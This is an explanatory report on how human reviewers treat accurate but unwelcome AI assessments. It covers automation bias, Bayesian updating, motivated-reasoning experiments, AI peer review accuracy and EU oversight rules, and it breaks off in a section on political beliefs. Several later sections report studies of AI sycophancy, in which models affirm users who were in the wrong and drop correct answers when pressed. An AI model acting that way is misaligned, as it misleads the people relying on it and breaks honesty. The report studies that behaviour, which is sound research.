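# How Human Reviewers Respond to Accurate but Unwelcome AI Assessments

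## Approval steps and what makes a correct assessment unwelcome

An approval step is a point in a process where an AI system's output takes effect only if a person accepts it. For example, a radiologist confirms or corrects a draft report on a scan, a recruiter keeps or discards a ranking of applicants, and an editor decides whether to send an AI-written critique to the manuscript's writers. In this report, an "assessment" is any such output, whether a judgement, score, finding or recommendation. The "reviewer" is the person who has authority to accept, change or reject the assessment, or whose rating decides what happens to it. Organisations add approval steps mainly to catch AI systems' mistakes, but the same authority lets reviewers reject correct assessments, and they sometimes have reasons to want to.

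Suppose a company has an AI system review every software project before launch, and the review can delay the launch only if the project's manager signs it. On one project, the system correctly finds that nobody has tested recovery from a server failure and that the script for moving customer records to the new database drops some of them. It concludes that the project is not ready. Signing the review would delay the launch by a month, and the manager would have to explain why. If she refuses, the project ships on time, and the file shows that a responsible person read the review and disagreed with it, just as it would if she had corrected a real error by the AI.

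In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. They measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In the most demanding form they describe, overseers correct erroneous outputs and leave sound ones alone. By that standard, the manager's refusal is a failure of oversight, even though the procedure allows it. Gaube and colleagues also warn that oversight can introduce errors and biases, and they list motivation among the human factors on which it depends.

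### Four kinds of unwelcome assessment

An assessment, correct or not, is unwelcome when it contradicts, criticises or burdens the reviewer, or causes them a loss. The manager's case has all four features, but they often occur separately.

An accurate assessment can be unwelcome because it contradicts what the reviewer believes, even when no money or pride is at risk. A reviewer who sincerely told the board that a project was on schedule may not welcome an assessment that it isn't. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes how an AI model built by Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, kept predicting boiling points that disagreed with a reference database. The database was more than 75 years old, but Pios first assumed that the model was wrong. He then checked the original literature and found errors in the database.

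Accepting the verdict also costs money. The manager may lose a bonus tied to the launch date, and her employer loses a month of revenue. Even a reviewer with nothing to gain personally may reject an assessment out of loyalty to the firm.

The review is also partly a criticism of the manager, because testing recovery from a server failure was her job. If she accepted it, she would have to raise the finding, perhaps formally, with the engineer who marked the migration script as checked.

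These pressures differ in how much they bear on whether the assessment is right. A conflict with a well-founded belief is evidence against the assessment and a fair reason to check it again, while the size of a bonus is not evidence either way. A reviewer's objection to criticism of her own work falls between the two, because she knows the work better than anyone but also has the most reason to defend it. Reluctance to act against a colleague may be only discomfort, or it may reflect a sound view that a false accusation does more damage than a missed fault.

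### Accurate, inaccurate, welcome, unwelcome

Crossing accuracy with welcomeness gives four kinds of case.

| | Welcome to the manager | Unwelcome to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | The project is ready and the verdict is "ready". She should accept. Refusing would be a mistaken rejection, but she has no motive for it. | The project is not ready and the verdict is "not ready". She should accept. Refusing is a mistaken rejection, and she has a motive for it. |
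| **Inaccurate** | The project is not ready and the verdict is "ready". She should reject. Signing is a mistaken approval, and she has a motive for it. | The project is ready and the verdict is "not ready". She should reject. Signing would be a mistaken approval, but she has no motive for it. |

A mistaken rejection is the rejection of an accurate assessment, and a mistaken approval is the acceptance of an inaccurate one. Both terms describe the result, not the reviewer's reasons. An override is any decision that departs from the assessment, and it can be right or wrong. A self-interested rejection is one the reviewer makes because of what the assessment means for them, not because of evidence that it is wrong. Such a rejection can still be correct, as when a manager rejects a "not ready" assessment to protect her bonus and the assessment happens to be false.

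It follows that a reviewer who simply accepts good news and rejects bad news will be right whenever the good news is true and the bad news is false. If most cases are of that sort, her record will look respectable. Her preference does its damage on accurate bad news and inaccurate good news, and an overall accuracy figure mixes these with the easy cases. (Putting a number on what her approval is worth requires the separate error rates.)

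### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one of two tendencies that research on how people use machine advice has concentrated on. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from about 82% to 46%, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

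Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine. Researchers often measure discounting by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who first guesses 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, is still the standard demonstration. Some participants watched an algorithm make forecasts before choosing whether to bet on it or on a human. Because they had seen it make mistakes, they were less willing to bet on it than participants who had not watched it, even when they had also seen it beat the human.

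Automation bias and algorithm aversion describe how much a reviewer trusts an output, regardless of what it means for her. A reviewer with automation bias would tend to accept both "ready" and "not ready" without checking, and one with algorithm aversion would tend to doubt both. The manager may instead sign every "ready" without opening the file and go through every "not ready" line by line, looking for a flaw. She would then appear to have automation bias when the news is good and algorithm aversion when it is bad, though her average across the two might look like balanced judgement. Predicting her behaviour also requires considering what psychologists call outcome favourability, which is whether a decision goes the way the person judging it would like.

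### How often the machine is right

If AI assessments were usually wrong, human reviewers would rarely be mistaken in rejecting them, and the problem would be small. Scientific peer review is a good place to check how accurate the assessments are, because researchers can plant errors in a manuscript and see who finds them. Several studies from 2026 compare AI systems with referees, the experts who examine papers for journals.

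According to the Polish technology site GeekWeek, the best of 15 language models, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors planted in a set of clinical trial manuscripts, while human referees found 27%. The source is a preprint by a team under Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. The human figure comes from a 2008 experiment in which 607 referees read papers without knowing that they contained planted flaws. Nobody had asked them to list every error, and many may have stopped once they had found one serious enough to justify rejecting the paper. Some of today's standards for trials were also not yet in common use. To address the concern that the models had memorised the old manuscripts, Rust's team planted the same kinds of error in 58 trials published in 2026, and the best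 result was 99%.

Two further limits matter more for approval steps. First, the models reported faults in 14–29% of the control cases, where the researchers had planted none. Some of these may be real faults in published papers, but it is hard to say how many without an answer key for the originals. Second, the scoring was automatic. Gomenyuk (2026), on the Russian science site N + 1, reports that two AI models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, marked the reviews blind against a fixed key. Anthropic makes both of them and the top-scoring model.

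*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a much lower detection rate for errors planted in a single astrophysics paper. One author checked the reviews by hand and found that 12 AI systems had caught 31% of the errors on average. A panel of language models judging the same reviews put the figure at 35%, and in all five disagreements the panel credited a detection that the human rejected. This result does not contradict a 96% score for the best model on clinical trials, because it is an average over all 12 systems on one paper, and clinical trials follow strict and familiar templates. It does show that a detection rate from one field is a poor guide to the rate in another.

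Studies that plant errors test whether a system catches them, but a reviewer at an approval step has to judge whether a given criticism is correct. The best evidence on that comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own referees and from three AI systems.

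| Source of the criticisms | Rated correct | Rated correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human referee | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human referee | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI systems were wrong or unclear more often than the best referee on each paper, but their correct criticisms were more often important. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human report. An author would find these easiest to dismiss, since no colleague backs them up, but the scientists rated 82% of them correct, close to the 84% for criticisms that a human had also made. These ratings are judgements, and when two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time. The models date from late 2025, several releases behind those in Rust's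 test.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, make the boldest claim, and it should be discounted the most. They run rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays scholars well to review drafts. Times Higher Education reports that they matched 134 of its human reviews, covering 124 papers, with reviews by Claude Opus. An AI judge preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors preferred it in 87%, but they saw only ten pairs, so that figure represents 26 judgements out of 30 if each editor judged all ten. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that the judges never saw the papers, so they could compare how the reviews read but could not check whether the criticisms were true. He drew part of this objection from a critique he had asked Claude to write. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, calls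 the result a limited demonstration and wants an accountable editor to keep deciding what to publish. King and Worthington cite two other comparisons from 2026, one favouring the human reports at *BMJ Open* and one favouring AI reviews at a cardiology journal.

King also told Times Higher Education that everyone in ordinary peer review is trying not to offend everyone else, and that AI removes that restraint. If he is right, AI reviews will be blunter as well as more numerous.

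By Kim and colleagues' figures, about five in six AI criticisms are correct. An author who rejected every criticism would therefore be wrong about five times in six, and one who accepted every criticism would be wrong about one time in six, which is still often enough to matter.

### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes tools for ranking job applicants but probably not the manager's project review. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,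 training, authority and support.

Neither article mentions the opposite error, rejecting a correct output, or the possibility that the overseer stands to lose by accepting it. The duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

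### What a decisive study would need

A study of how people treat accurate but unwelcome assessments needs three things. Participants must have the authority to reject the assessment, because people may behave differently when their decision counts than when they are only giving an opinion. The correct answer must be known, or nobody can tell a mistaken rejection from a justified one. Participants must also stand to lose something they care about if they accept the assessment.

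Most studies meet only one or two of three conditions: the correct answer is known, the reviewer has something to lose by agreeing, and the reviewer is free to disagree. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, radiologists could reject suggestions whose accuracy the researchers knew, but they lost nothing by agreeing. Kim and colleagues' study includes a judgment of whether each criticism was correct, but it did not test how an author with something to lose would have rated it. A survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to a 2026 machine-learning conference has the opposite gap. Qazinform reports that 35% of them said Google's AI tool had found errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said its feedback led them to run more experiments. These researchers had a stake and were free to ignore the tool, but the survey did not establish which criticisms were correct, so it cannot show how many correct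 ones the other respondents dismissed.

An experiment with all three would randomly assign many managers an accurate or inaccurate version of the manager's review and pay half of them a bonus for launching on time. If the managers offered the bonus rejected the accurate "not ready" verdict more often, the difference between the two groups would measure self-interested rejection directly.

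## Telling self-interested rejection from reasonable doubt

Without such an experiment, an employer usually has only the assessment and the manager's refusal to sign it. The refusal doesn't show that she was protecting herself. She probably wouldn't have proposed a project she thought was unready, so a "not ready" verdict is surprising as well as unwelcome, and a sensible person would doubt a surprising verdict even if it were welcome.

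Measuring how far she moved does not settle the matter either. Here is the weight of advice as a formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the manager expects the transfer of customer records to take 10 days, the AI estimates 30, and she settles on 14. She has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.2, which could be stubbornness or exactly right, depending on how accurate her estimates are compared with the AI's. If their errors are independent and unbiased, the best weight is 0.5 when the errors are about the same size, 0.8 when hers are typically twice as large as the AI's, and 0.2 when hers are half as large.

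### How far a verdict should move a reviewer

A verdict such as "not ready" isn't a number, so the natural standard for it is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(unready, given the verdict) = P(verdict, if unready) × P(unready) / P(verdict)

Suppose the manager is 80% sure that her project is ready, and the AI is right 85% of the time whether a project is ready or not. Out of 100 projects like hers, 20 would be unready, and the AI would flag 17 of them. It would also wrongly flag 12 of the 80 that were ready. Since 17 of the 29 flagged projects are unready, a flag should raise her estimate that her project is unready from 20% to about 59%. Even with an AI this accurate, a manager who reasons perfectly should still see about a 41% chance that her project is ready.

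Few reviewers know how accurate a system is on their own kind of case. Suppose the manager thinks the AI is equally likely to be right 85% of the time or 50% of the time, so on average she expects it to be right 67.5% of the time. The same arithmetic then gives 13.5 correct flags and 26 false ones, and she should raise her estimate of the probability that her project is unready to only about 34%.

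Her opinion of the AI should change as well. The good system would flag 29 of the 100 projects and the useless one would flag 50, so a flag should lower her confidence that she has the good system from 50% to about 37%. A verdict of "ready" should have raised it to about 59%. Even a manager with no bonus or pride at stake would therefore think better of the AI after good news and worse of it after bad news.

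*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) bases a model of the news business on this inference. Consumers in the model do not know how good a news source is, and they rationally rate it more highly when its reports match what they expected. News firms therefore have a reason to slant reports toward their customers' beliefs, even when this leaves everyone worse off. The model predicts less slant when consumers also receive independent evidence of the truth. According to Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, an account of the model for general readers, a surprising report that turns out to be true raises confidence in its source.

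The manager could get such evidence by running the recovery test. If the test fails, her belief that the AI is the good system should rise from 37% to 63%, well above where it began, because the good system flags 85% of unready projects and the useless one flags 50%. If she rejects the verdict without testing anything, she has no reason to raise her belief from 37%, and she will be harder to persuade next time. Her willingness to check is better evidence about her motives than the rejection, because someone who honestly doubts the verdict has a reason to run an easy test, while someone protecting a launch date may prefer not to know the result.

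### What the reviewer knows and the AI does not

Private information is anything relevant that the reviewer knows and the AI did not have. For example, the engineers may have run the recovery test successfully on Friday without uploading the result. If missing records lead the AI to flag almost every project, ready or not, the flag is almost no evidence of whether this one is ready. Overriding it is then a proper use of the manager's authority, and one of the main reasons to have a person at the approval step.

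The table applies Bayes' rule to three managers who each start 80% sure the project is ready. The last column treats "not ready" as advice that the probability of a fault is 100%.

| What the manager believes about the AI | Probability of "unready" after the verdict | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| It is right 85% of the time | 59% | 0.48 |
| It is equally likely to be right 85% of the time or no better than chance | 34% | 0.18 |
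| It flags 85% of unready projects, but also 80% of ready ones with missing records like hers | 21% | 0.01 |

All three reason correctly from what they believe. An outsider who saw only the weights might call the last manager biased.

Private information is also easy to claim after the fact. To apply Bayes' rule, a reviewer needs to estimate how likely the AI is to give this verdict in a case that looks like this one to her, and she cannot get that from an overall accuracy figure. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) shows that if she may assume anything about that chance, any change of belief is consistent with Bayes' rule, as long as she was not completely certain at the start. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is how messages come to depend on the truth.) A single case therefore proves little, because a manager who barely changed her mind can always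 say that the AI tends to fail on projects like hers, and she may be right.

A reviewer can also overrate what she knows. If her confidence comes from the same progress reports that the AI read, she should not treat her view as separate evidence that outweighs the AI's assessment. Kovach and colleagues cite research in which radiologists ignored this kind of overlap and also gave AI predictions too little weight.

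### Reviewers with nothing at stake

To tell whether a reviewer's stake changes her behaviour, we need to know how people respond to contradiction when they have no stake. An experiment by Kovach and colleagues comes close to providing this baseline. They showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces each and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then answered "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer or keep it. A $6 bonus depended on the accuracy of one randomly chosen answer. The correct ages were known, and participants had no reason to prefer one verdict to the other.

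Participants changed their estimates more when the AI contradicted them than when it agreed. Those who had put the probability of "Over 21" at 10% or less, and then saw the AI answer "Over 21", moved from an average of 2.5% to 31.8%. Those who had put it at 90% or more, and then saw "Under 21", moved from 97.6% to 77.6%. When the AI confirmed an extreme belief, the average change was about one percentage point. Part of this difference arises because someone at 97% can rise by only three points. But contradiction also moved people with extreme beliefs much further than people near the middle, who shifted by about 8 points.

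Bayes' rule would give almost the reverse. The AI labelled about 83% of the people over 21, and 30% of the rest, as "Over 21". If a participant's impression and the AI's verdict were independent given the person's age, a participant who started at 2.5% should have moved only to about 7%, and one who started at 45% to about 69%. Participants overreacted when they had seemed most certain and underreacted when they were unsure. One possible reason is that they were less certain than their answers suggested. They typically gave their first answer within four seconds, and an answer of 2% may have meant little more than "looks young to me".

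The result counts against the idea that people refuse to change their minds whenever a machine contradicts them. If managers resist "not ready" verdicts much more strongly than these participants resisted the AI, the strength of their original belief or their stake in the launch would explain that resistance better than contradiction alone.

A typical participant who moved this far would still have rejected "Over 21" if forced to choose, because an average of 31.8% is below one half. Participants left their answers unchanged in 78.6% of all rounds, including those where the AI agreed with them, and 8.5% of participants never changed an answer. If an answer counts as correct when it falls on the right side of 50%, their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%. The AI's accuracy was 76.3%, so they would have done better by adopting its verdict every time. People therefore make many mistaken rejections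 with no motive to do so, and a count of a manager's mistaken rejections overstates her self-interest unless one subtracts this baseline.

Kovach and colleagues also told half the participants how accurate the AI was. This group updated in much the same way as the others. When asked afterwards, they estimated its accuracy at 68% on average, although they had been told in the instructions that it was about 76%. Publishing an accuracy rate may therefore remove less reasonable doubt than one would hope.

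The experiment also illustrates that a weight of advice is hard to calculate from a verdict, because the result depends on the probability the verdict is taken to mean. In one model that Kovach and colleagues fitted, "Over 21" means a probability of about 85%, and the weight participants gave the AI is 0.30. In another, fitted to the same behaviour, the words mean only 50%, the lowest probability consistent with them, and the weight is 0.56.

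### Separating bad news from surprising news

Treating good and bad news differently is not enough to show a motive. Lazzaro, Sharot and colleagues (2016), in *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change*, found that people who doubted man-made climate change revised their beliefs when told that warming would probably be lower than they had thought, but not when told that it would probably be higher. This could be wishful thinking, or it could be the inference in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, since a sceptic has grounds to trust a source less when it predicts more warming.

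Economists have tried to separate self-interested rejection from reasonable doubt by controlling how reliable the news is and varying whether the recipient cares about it. In *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) gave people objective feedback about their intelligence and looks. After good news, participants revised their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. After bad news, they took too little account of the strength of the evidence, revised their beliefs much less predictably, and became reluctant to learn more. In a neutral comparison task, the direction of the news made no difference.

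In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2022) found a similar bias. They asked people to estimate their chance of having scored in the top half on an intelligence test, then gave them hints that were correct 75% of the time. Participants gave positive hints substantially more weight than negative ones, and changed their estimates too little in response to both. When some of them did the same task on behalf of a robot, both biases were much weaker.

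*Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2018) argues that a single comparison task of this sort can mislead. Its 326 participants, recruited at New York University, judged the probability of four events: two rolls of dice, a correct guess about the temperature on a past day, and a score in the top 15% on a quiz. For each event, participants drew a token that either paid them $80 if the event had occurred or paid nothing extra. They then received three hints, each correct two times in three. Because the tokens were drawn at random, having $80 at stake could not reflect what a participant already believed.

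In the table below, a weight of 1 means that people responded to a hint as strongly as Bayes' rule requires. "Something at stake" covers the $80 prizes and participants' own quiz scores.

| | Weight on "yes, it happened" | Weight on "no, it didn't" |
|---|---|---|
| Something at stake | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Nothing at stake | 0.58 | 0.81 |

With the pooled weights, someone who starts at 50% rises to about 60% after a "yes", where Bayes' rule gives 67%, and falls to about 37% after a "no", where it gives 33%. Participants with a stake gave bad news more weight than good news, the opposite of what Möbius and colleagues found. Participants without a stake did the same. Coutts attributes part of the pattern to the sequence of hints participants saw. The events were rare, so 63% of hints were negative, and participants who had seen more negative hints gave more weight to further negative hints.

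Participants were more lopsided about their own quiz scores than about a randomly chosen partner's. If Coutts had compared only those two conditions, he might have wrongly concluded that pride was at work. But the dice produced a similar imbalance, even though participants had no pride at stake in them.

Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, also found no good-news bias when only money was at stake. His participants judged draws from two urns for smaller sums, and their beliefs stayed close to Bayes' rule. None of these experiments involved an AI system or asked participants to approve or reject an assessment. The questions had correct answers, and in some conditions participants had a stake in them, so the results bear on what people believe after bad news and only indirectly on what they would approve.

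*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024) counts three experiments of this general kind in which people updated their beliefs more on good news than on bad, and five in which they did not. Thaler argues that people's general slowness to update can hide the effect of a motive, and he designed a test in which a perfect reasoner would not update at all.

Thaler first asked participants to estimate numbers, such as the US murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, by giving a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them that the true answer was higher or lower than their figure. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and participants had to estimate the chance that the source was the truthful one. Because they considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely to be true, neither message gave them a reason to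 trust or distrust the source, so a participant who trusted "higher" more than "lower" was showing a preference.

Thaler found that roughly 900 Americans who favoured one political party trusted a message 9 percentage points more when it suited their party than when it did not. The gap appeared on eight of nine political topics and again in a replication a year later. Participants also put more trust in messages saying they had outperformed others in the experiment, which is closer to the manager's position. They spent about 15 seconds on each message whether or not it was welcome, so extra scrutiny of unwelcome messages does not explain the gap.

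Participants also trusted false messages about 6 points more than true ones on the political questions, but not on neutral questions. Their first answers to the political questions tended to err in the direction they favoured, so a true message usually corrected them and a false one usually reinforced the mistake. They discounted accurate assessments because the assessments were unwelcome, even though Thaler was paying them for accuracy.

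Thaler's results also suggest that the motive acts mainly through people's trust in the source. Half of the participants could revise their original answers after seeing the message, and they more often revised them in their party's direction. This difference almost vanished once Thaler accounted for how much they trusted each message. If reviewers behave the same way, those who reject an assessment out of self-interest will usually say, sincerely, that the AI is unreliable, just as reasonable doubters would. The role of trust may also help explain the conflicting results. Coutts told his participants exactly how reliable the hints were, which left little room for convenient doubts about the source, although Möbius and colleagues did find a bias with hints of known reliability. A reviewer rarely has such a figure for the case in front of her.

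Difficult subject matter may also make self-interested rejection more likely. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026), a study of how people judge political news, reports more motivated reasoning on complex topics than on simple ones. Participants with higher cognitive ability were better overall at accepting correct news that contradicted their positions, but on some topics higher ability made the bias worse, so choosing reviewers for their ability does not guarantee unbiased judgments.

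A 9-point loss of trust has a modest effect compared with honest uncertainty about the AI. If the manager who thought the AI equally likely to be good or useless cut her initial trust from 50% to 41%, she would put the chance of a fault at about 31% instead of 34% after a "not ready" verdict. Had she known the AI was the good one, she would have put it at 59%, so her honest uncertainty had already lowered her estimate by about 25 points. The comparison is rough, because a threat to a career may distort trust more than a question about murder rates does, but it suggests that many rejections that look self-interested would happen anyway.

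Self-interest can also affect a manager's decision without distorting her beliefs. At 34%, she should still delay the launch if launching an unready project would cost the company more than about twice as much as delaying a ready one. She may accept that figure but still refuse to sign, because she would lose the bonus and someone else would deal with the lost records. Experiments that pay people for accurate beliefs cannot detect this. To detect it, the bonus experiment described earlier would also have to record each manager's risk estimate, so that researchers could compare managers who had made the same estimate.

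## When the assessment contradicts what the reviewer believes

Suppose the manager has no bonus at stake and nobody minds if the launch is late. She has looked at the project and thinks it is ready, but the AI has concluded that it isn't. To accept the AI's conclusion, she would have to give up only her belief that she was right.

Most of the evidence on how people respond to assessments that contradict their beliefs comes from ratings. Giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down, or scoring a conversation two out of five, is a very simple form of review. The rating does not stop that answer from taking effect, but it can affect which version of a system people get in future. Rating studies only partly meet the conditions for a decisive study. Raters are free to disapprove, and the answers can challenge their opinions, but the questions seldom have a correct answer because researchers have mostly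 studied contested opinions and personal advice.

### How researchers define and measure sycophancy

Many of these studies compare a candid AI system with a sycophantic one, which tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Researchers measure sycophancy in several ways. The simplest is to put the user's opinion in the question and count how often the model's answer matches it. If there are two possible answers, a model that ignored the opinion should match it about half the time. Researchers also argue against a model's correct answer and count how often the model abandons it. Others request feedback on the same poem or argument twice, once with a remark such as "I really like this", and check whether the remark makes the feedback more positive.

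Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use a broader idea that they call social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and a chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", the chatbot has contradicted the user's statement and flattered the user anyway. Their measure counts only responses that take an explicit position on what the user did:

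action endorsement rate = affirming responses / (affirming + non-affirming responses)

Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. In every post they chose, readers had judged the writer to be at fault, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

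*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) counts any active affirmation of a user's views and reasoning as sycophantic, whether or not the user is right. Preferring a system that is sycophantic in this sense is therefore not always a mistake. Only tests with an answer key can show when it is.

### A more accurate model that people liked less

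In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) combined tests of that kind with ratings from users. They made four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by changing only its standing instructions. The objective version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, and stay respectful. The default version had no special instructions. The gently sycophantic version was instructed to look for merit in the user's view and soften any criticism, and the strongly sycophantic version was instructed to agree even when the facts contradicted the user.

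The default version was already fairly sycophantic. On one set of survey questions, it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one. The objective version was therefore close to neutral rather than contrarian. When users said they liked a piece of work, the default version's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of comparisons, excluding ties, compared with 65.2% for the objective version.

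The table shows accuracy alongside user ratings. The two accuracy columns come from different sets of questions. In the second set, a simulated user kept arguing for another answer after the model had given its own. Users rated the versions on five-point scales, and the rating figures show how far each version scored above the objective one after statistical adjustment.

| Version | Accuracy without pressure | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
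|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Gently sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The instructions barely changed what the model knew, but they greatly changed how often it abandoned a correct answer.

The ratings come from a study in which 200 people each talked with one version of the AI about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On average, participants rated the objective version 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. They also trusted the objective version about half a point less than the default.

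Participants changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the default, but the overall comparison of all four versions narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056).

In a second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They asked their version of the model for feedback at least twice and then revised. People who used the objective version added about 15 words to each email, compared with 9 for the default and 7 for the gently sycophantic version. The emails improved slightly with all four versions, by between 0.24 and 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and their final quality did not differ detectably between versions. Another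 language model scored the emails, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the task may have been too easy to reveal much.

An organisation that chose a version by its ratings would choose the default over the objective version, which was about 22 percentage points more accurate under pressure. It would have no reason to choose a sycophantic version, because neither was rated significantly higher than the default. But the accuracy figures come from factual questions and the ratings come from policy discussions with no answer key, so these results do not show that anyone preferred a false answer to a true one.

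Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed tone and agreement together. Participants may have minded being contradicted, or only the tone in which the objective version did it. If only the tone bothered them, a more tactful system could disagree just as often without being rated lower.

### Agreement and tone

In one of three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong. Each read an AI reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Participants preferred the endorsing replies, but a warm style did not significantly raise their ratings of quality, their trust or their wish to use the AI again.

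Across all three experiments, with 2,405 participants, people rated the endorsing replies about 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use the same source again. The third experiment is the most realistic, because 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system over eight rounds, but it is also the only one without an outside verdict on who was right. In the imagined disputes, the readers' vote is a rough substitute for a correct answer, and participants gave lower ratings to the replies that agreed with it.

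These results make agreement the likelier cause, but they do not rule out tone. Cheng and colleagues tested warmth, and a warm reply can still be blunt about what someone did wrong. They also compared approval with disapproval without including a neutral reply, so the difference could reflect enjoyment of being supported, dislike of being criticised, or both.

Ibrahim and colleagues added the missing neutral condition. They gave three versions of GPT-4o the same instructions on tone and style, and varied only how each treated the user's views. The sycophantic version affirmed them, another challenged them, and the neutral one used a second step to delete validating language from each reply. In the last of their five studies, 500 people described a personal situation, talked briefly with all three versions without knowing which was which, and picked the one they would most like to continue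 with. Even with tone held roughly constant, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance.

### When people choose the adviser that disagrees

An experiment by Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, suggests the opposite. They separated an adviser's recommendation from the reasons for it. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers.

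One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. Park and colleagues assumed that someone who ranked caring for others above achievement would prefer to go. One adviser recommended going because being there shows care. Another recommended going because it would show competence and help the person's reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

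When participants chose which adviser to ask, 40% of their choices went to the one that reasoned from their values to the opposite decision, 31% to the one that matched both their values and their presumed decision, and 29% to the one that matched only the decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative if it rests on something they care about. This would be encouraging for approval steps, because the manager might then welcome a "not ready" verdict that appealed to her concern for customers.

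But Park and colleagues inferred participants' preferred decisions from the questionnaire instead of asking for them. Suppose participants ignored the reasons and always picked an adviser who recommended what they would have done anyway. If the questionnaire predicted their decisions correctly only 60% of the time, the third adviser would still get 40% of the choices, and the other two would share the remaining 60%. The observed figures closely match this. The study therefore shows that people will choose advice against the option their general values seem to favour, but it doesn't show that they will choose advice against their own conclusion.

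The preference also weakened when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as screening job candidates or replying to an apology. Their choices shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser that matched only their reasons towards the one that matched both, and no adviser was reliably preferred. They declined to use any adviser in 12% of cases when they would only consult it, and in 38% when it would act for them. An approval step resembles these tasks more than reading advice does, since the assessment will take effect. The comparison is imperfect because participants chose for the new tasks without seeing what the advisers would recommend.

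### Political beliefs

Political opinions are a harder test than a birthday party because people often hold them firmly. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first gave their view on an issue such as gun control and said how certain they were. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to validate their beliefs, or one meant to challenge them.

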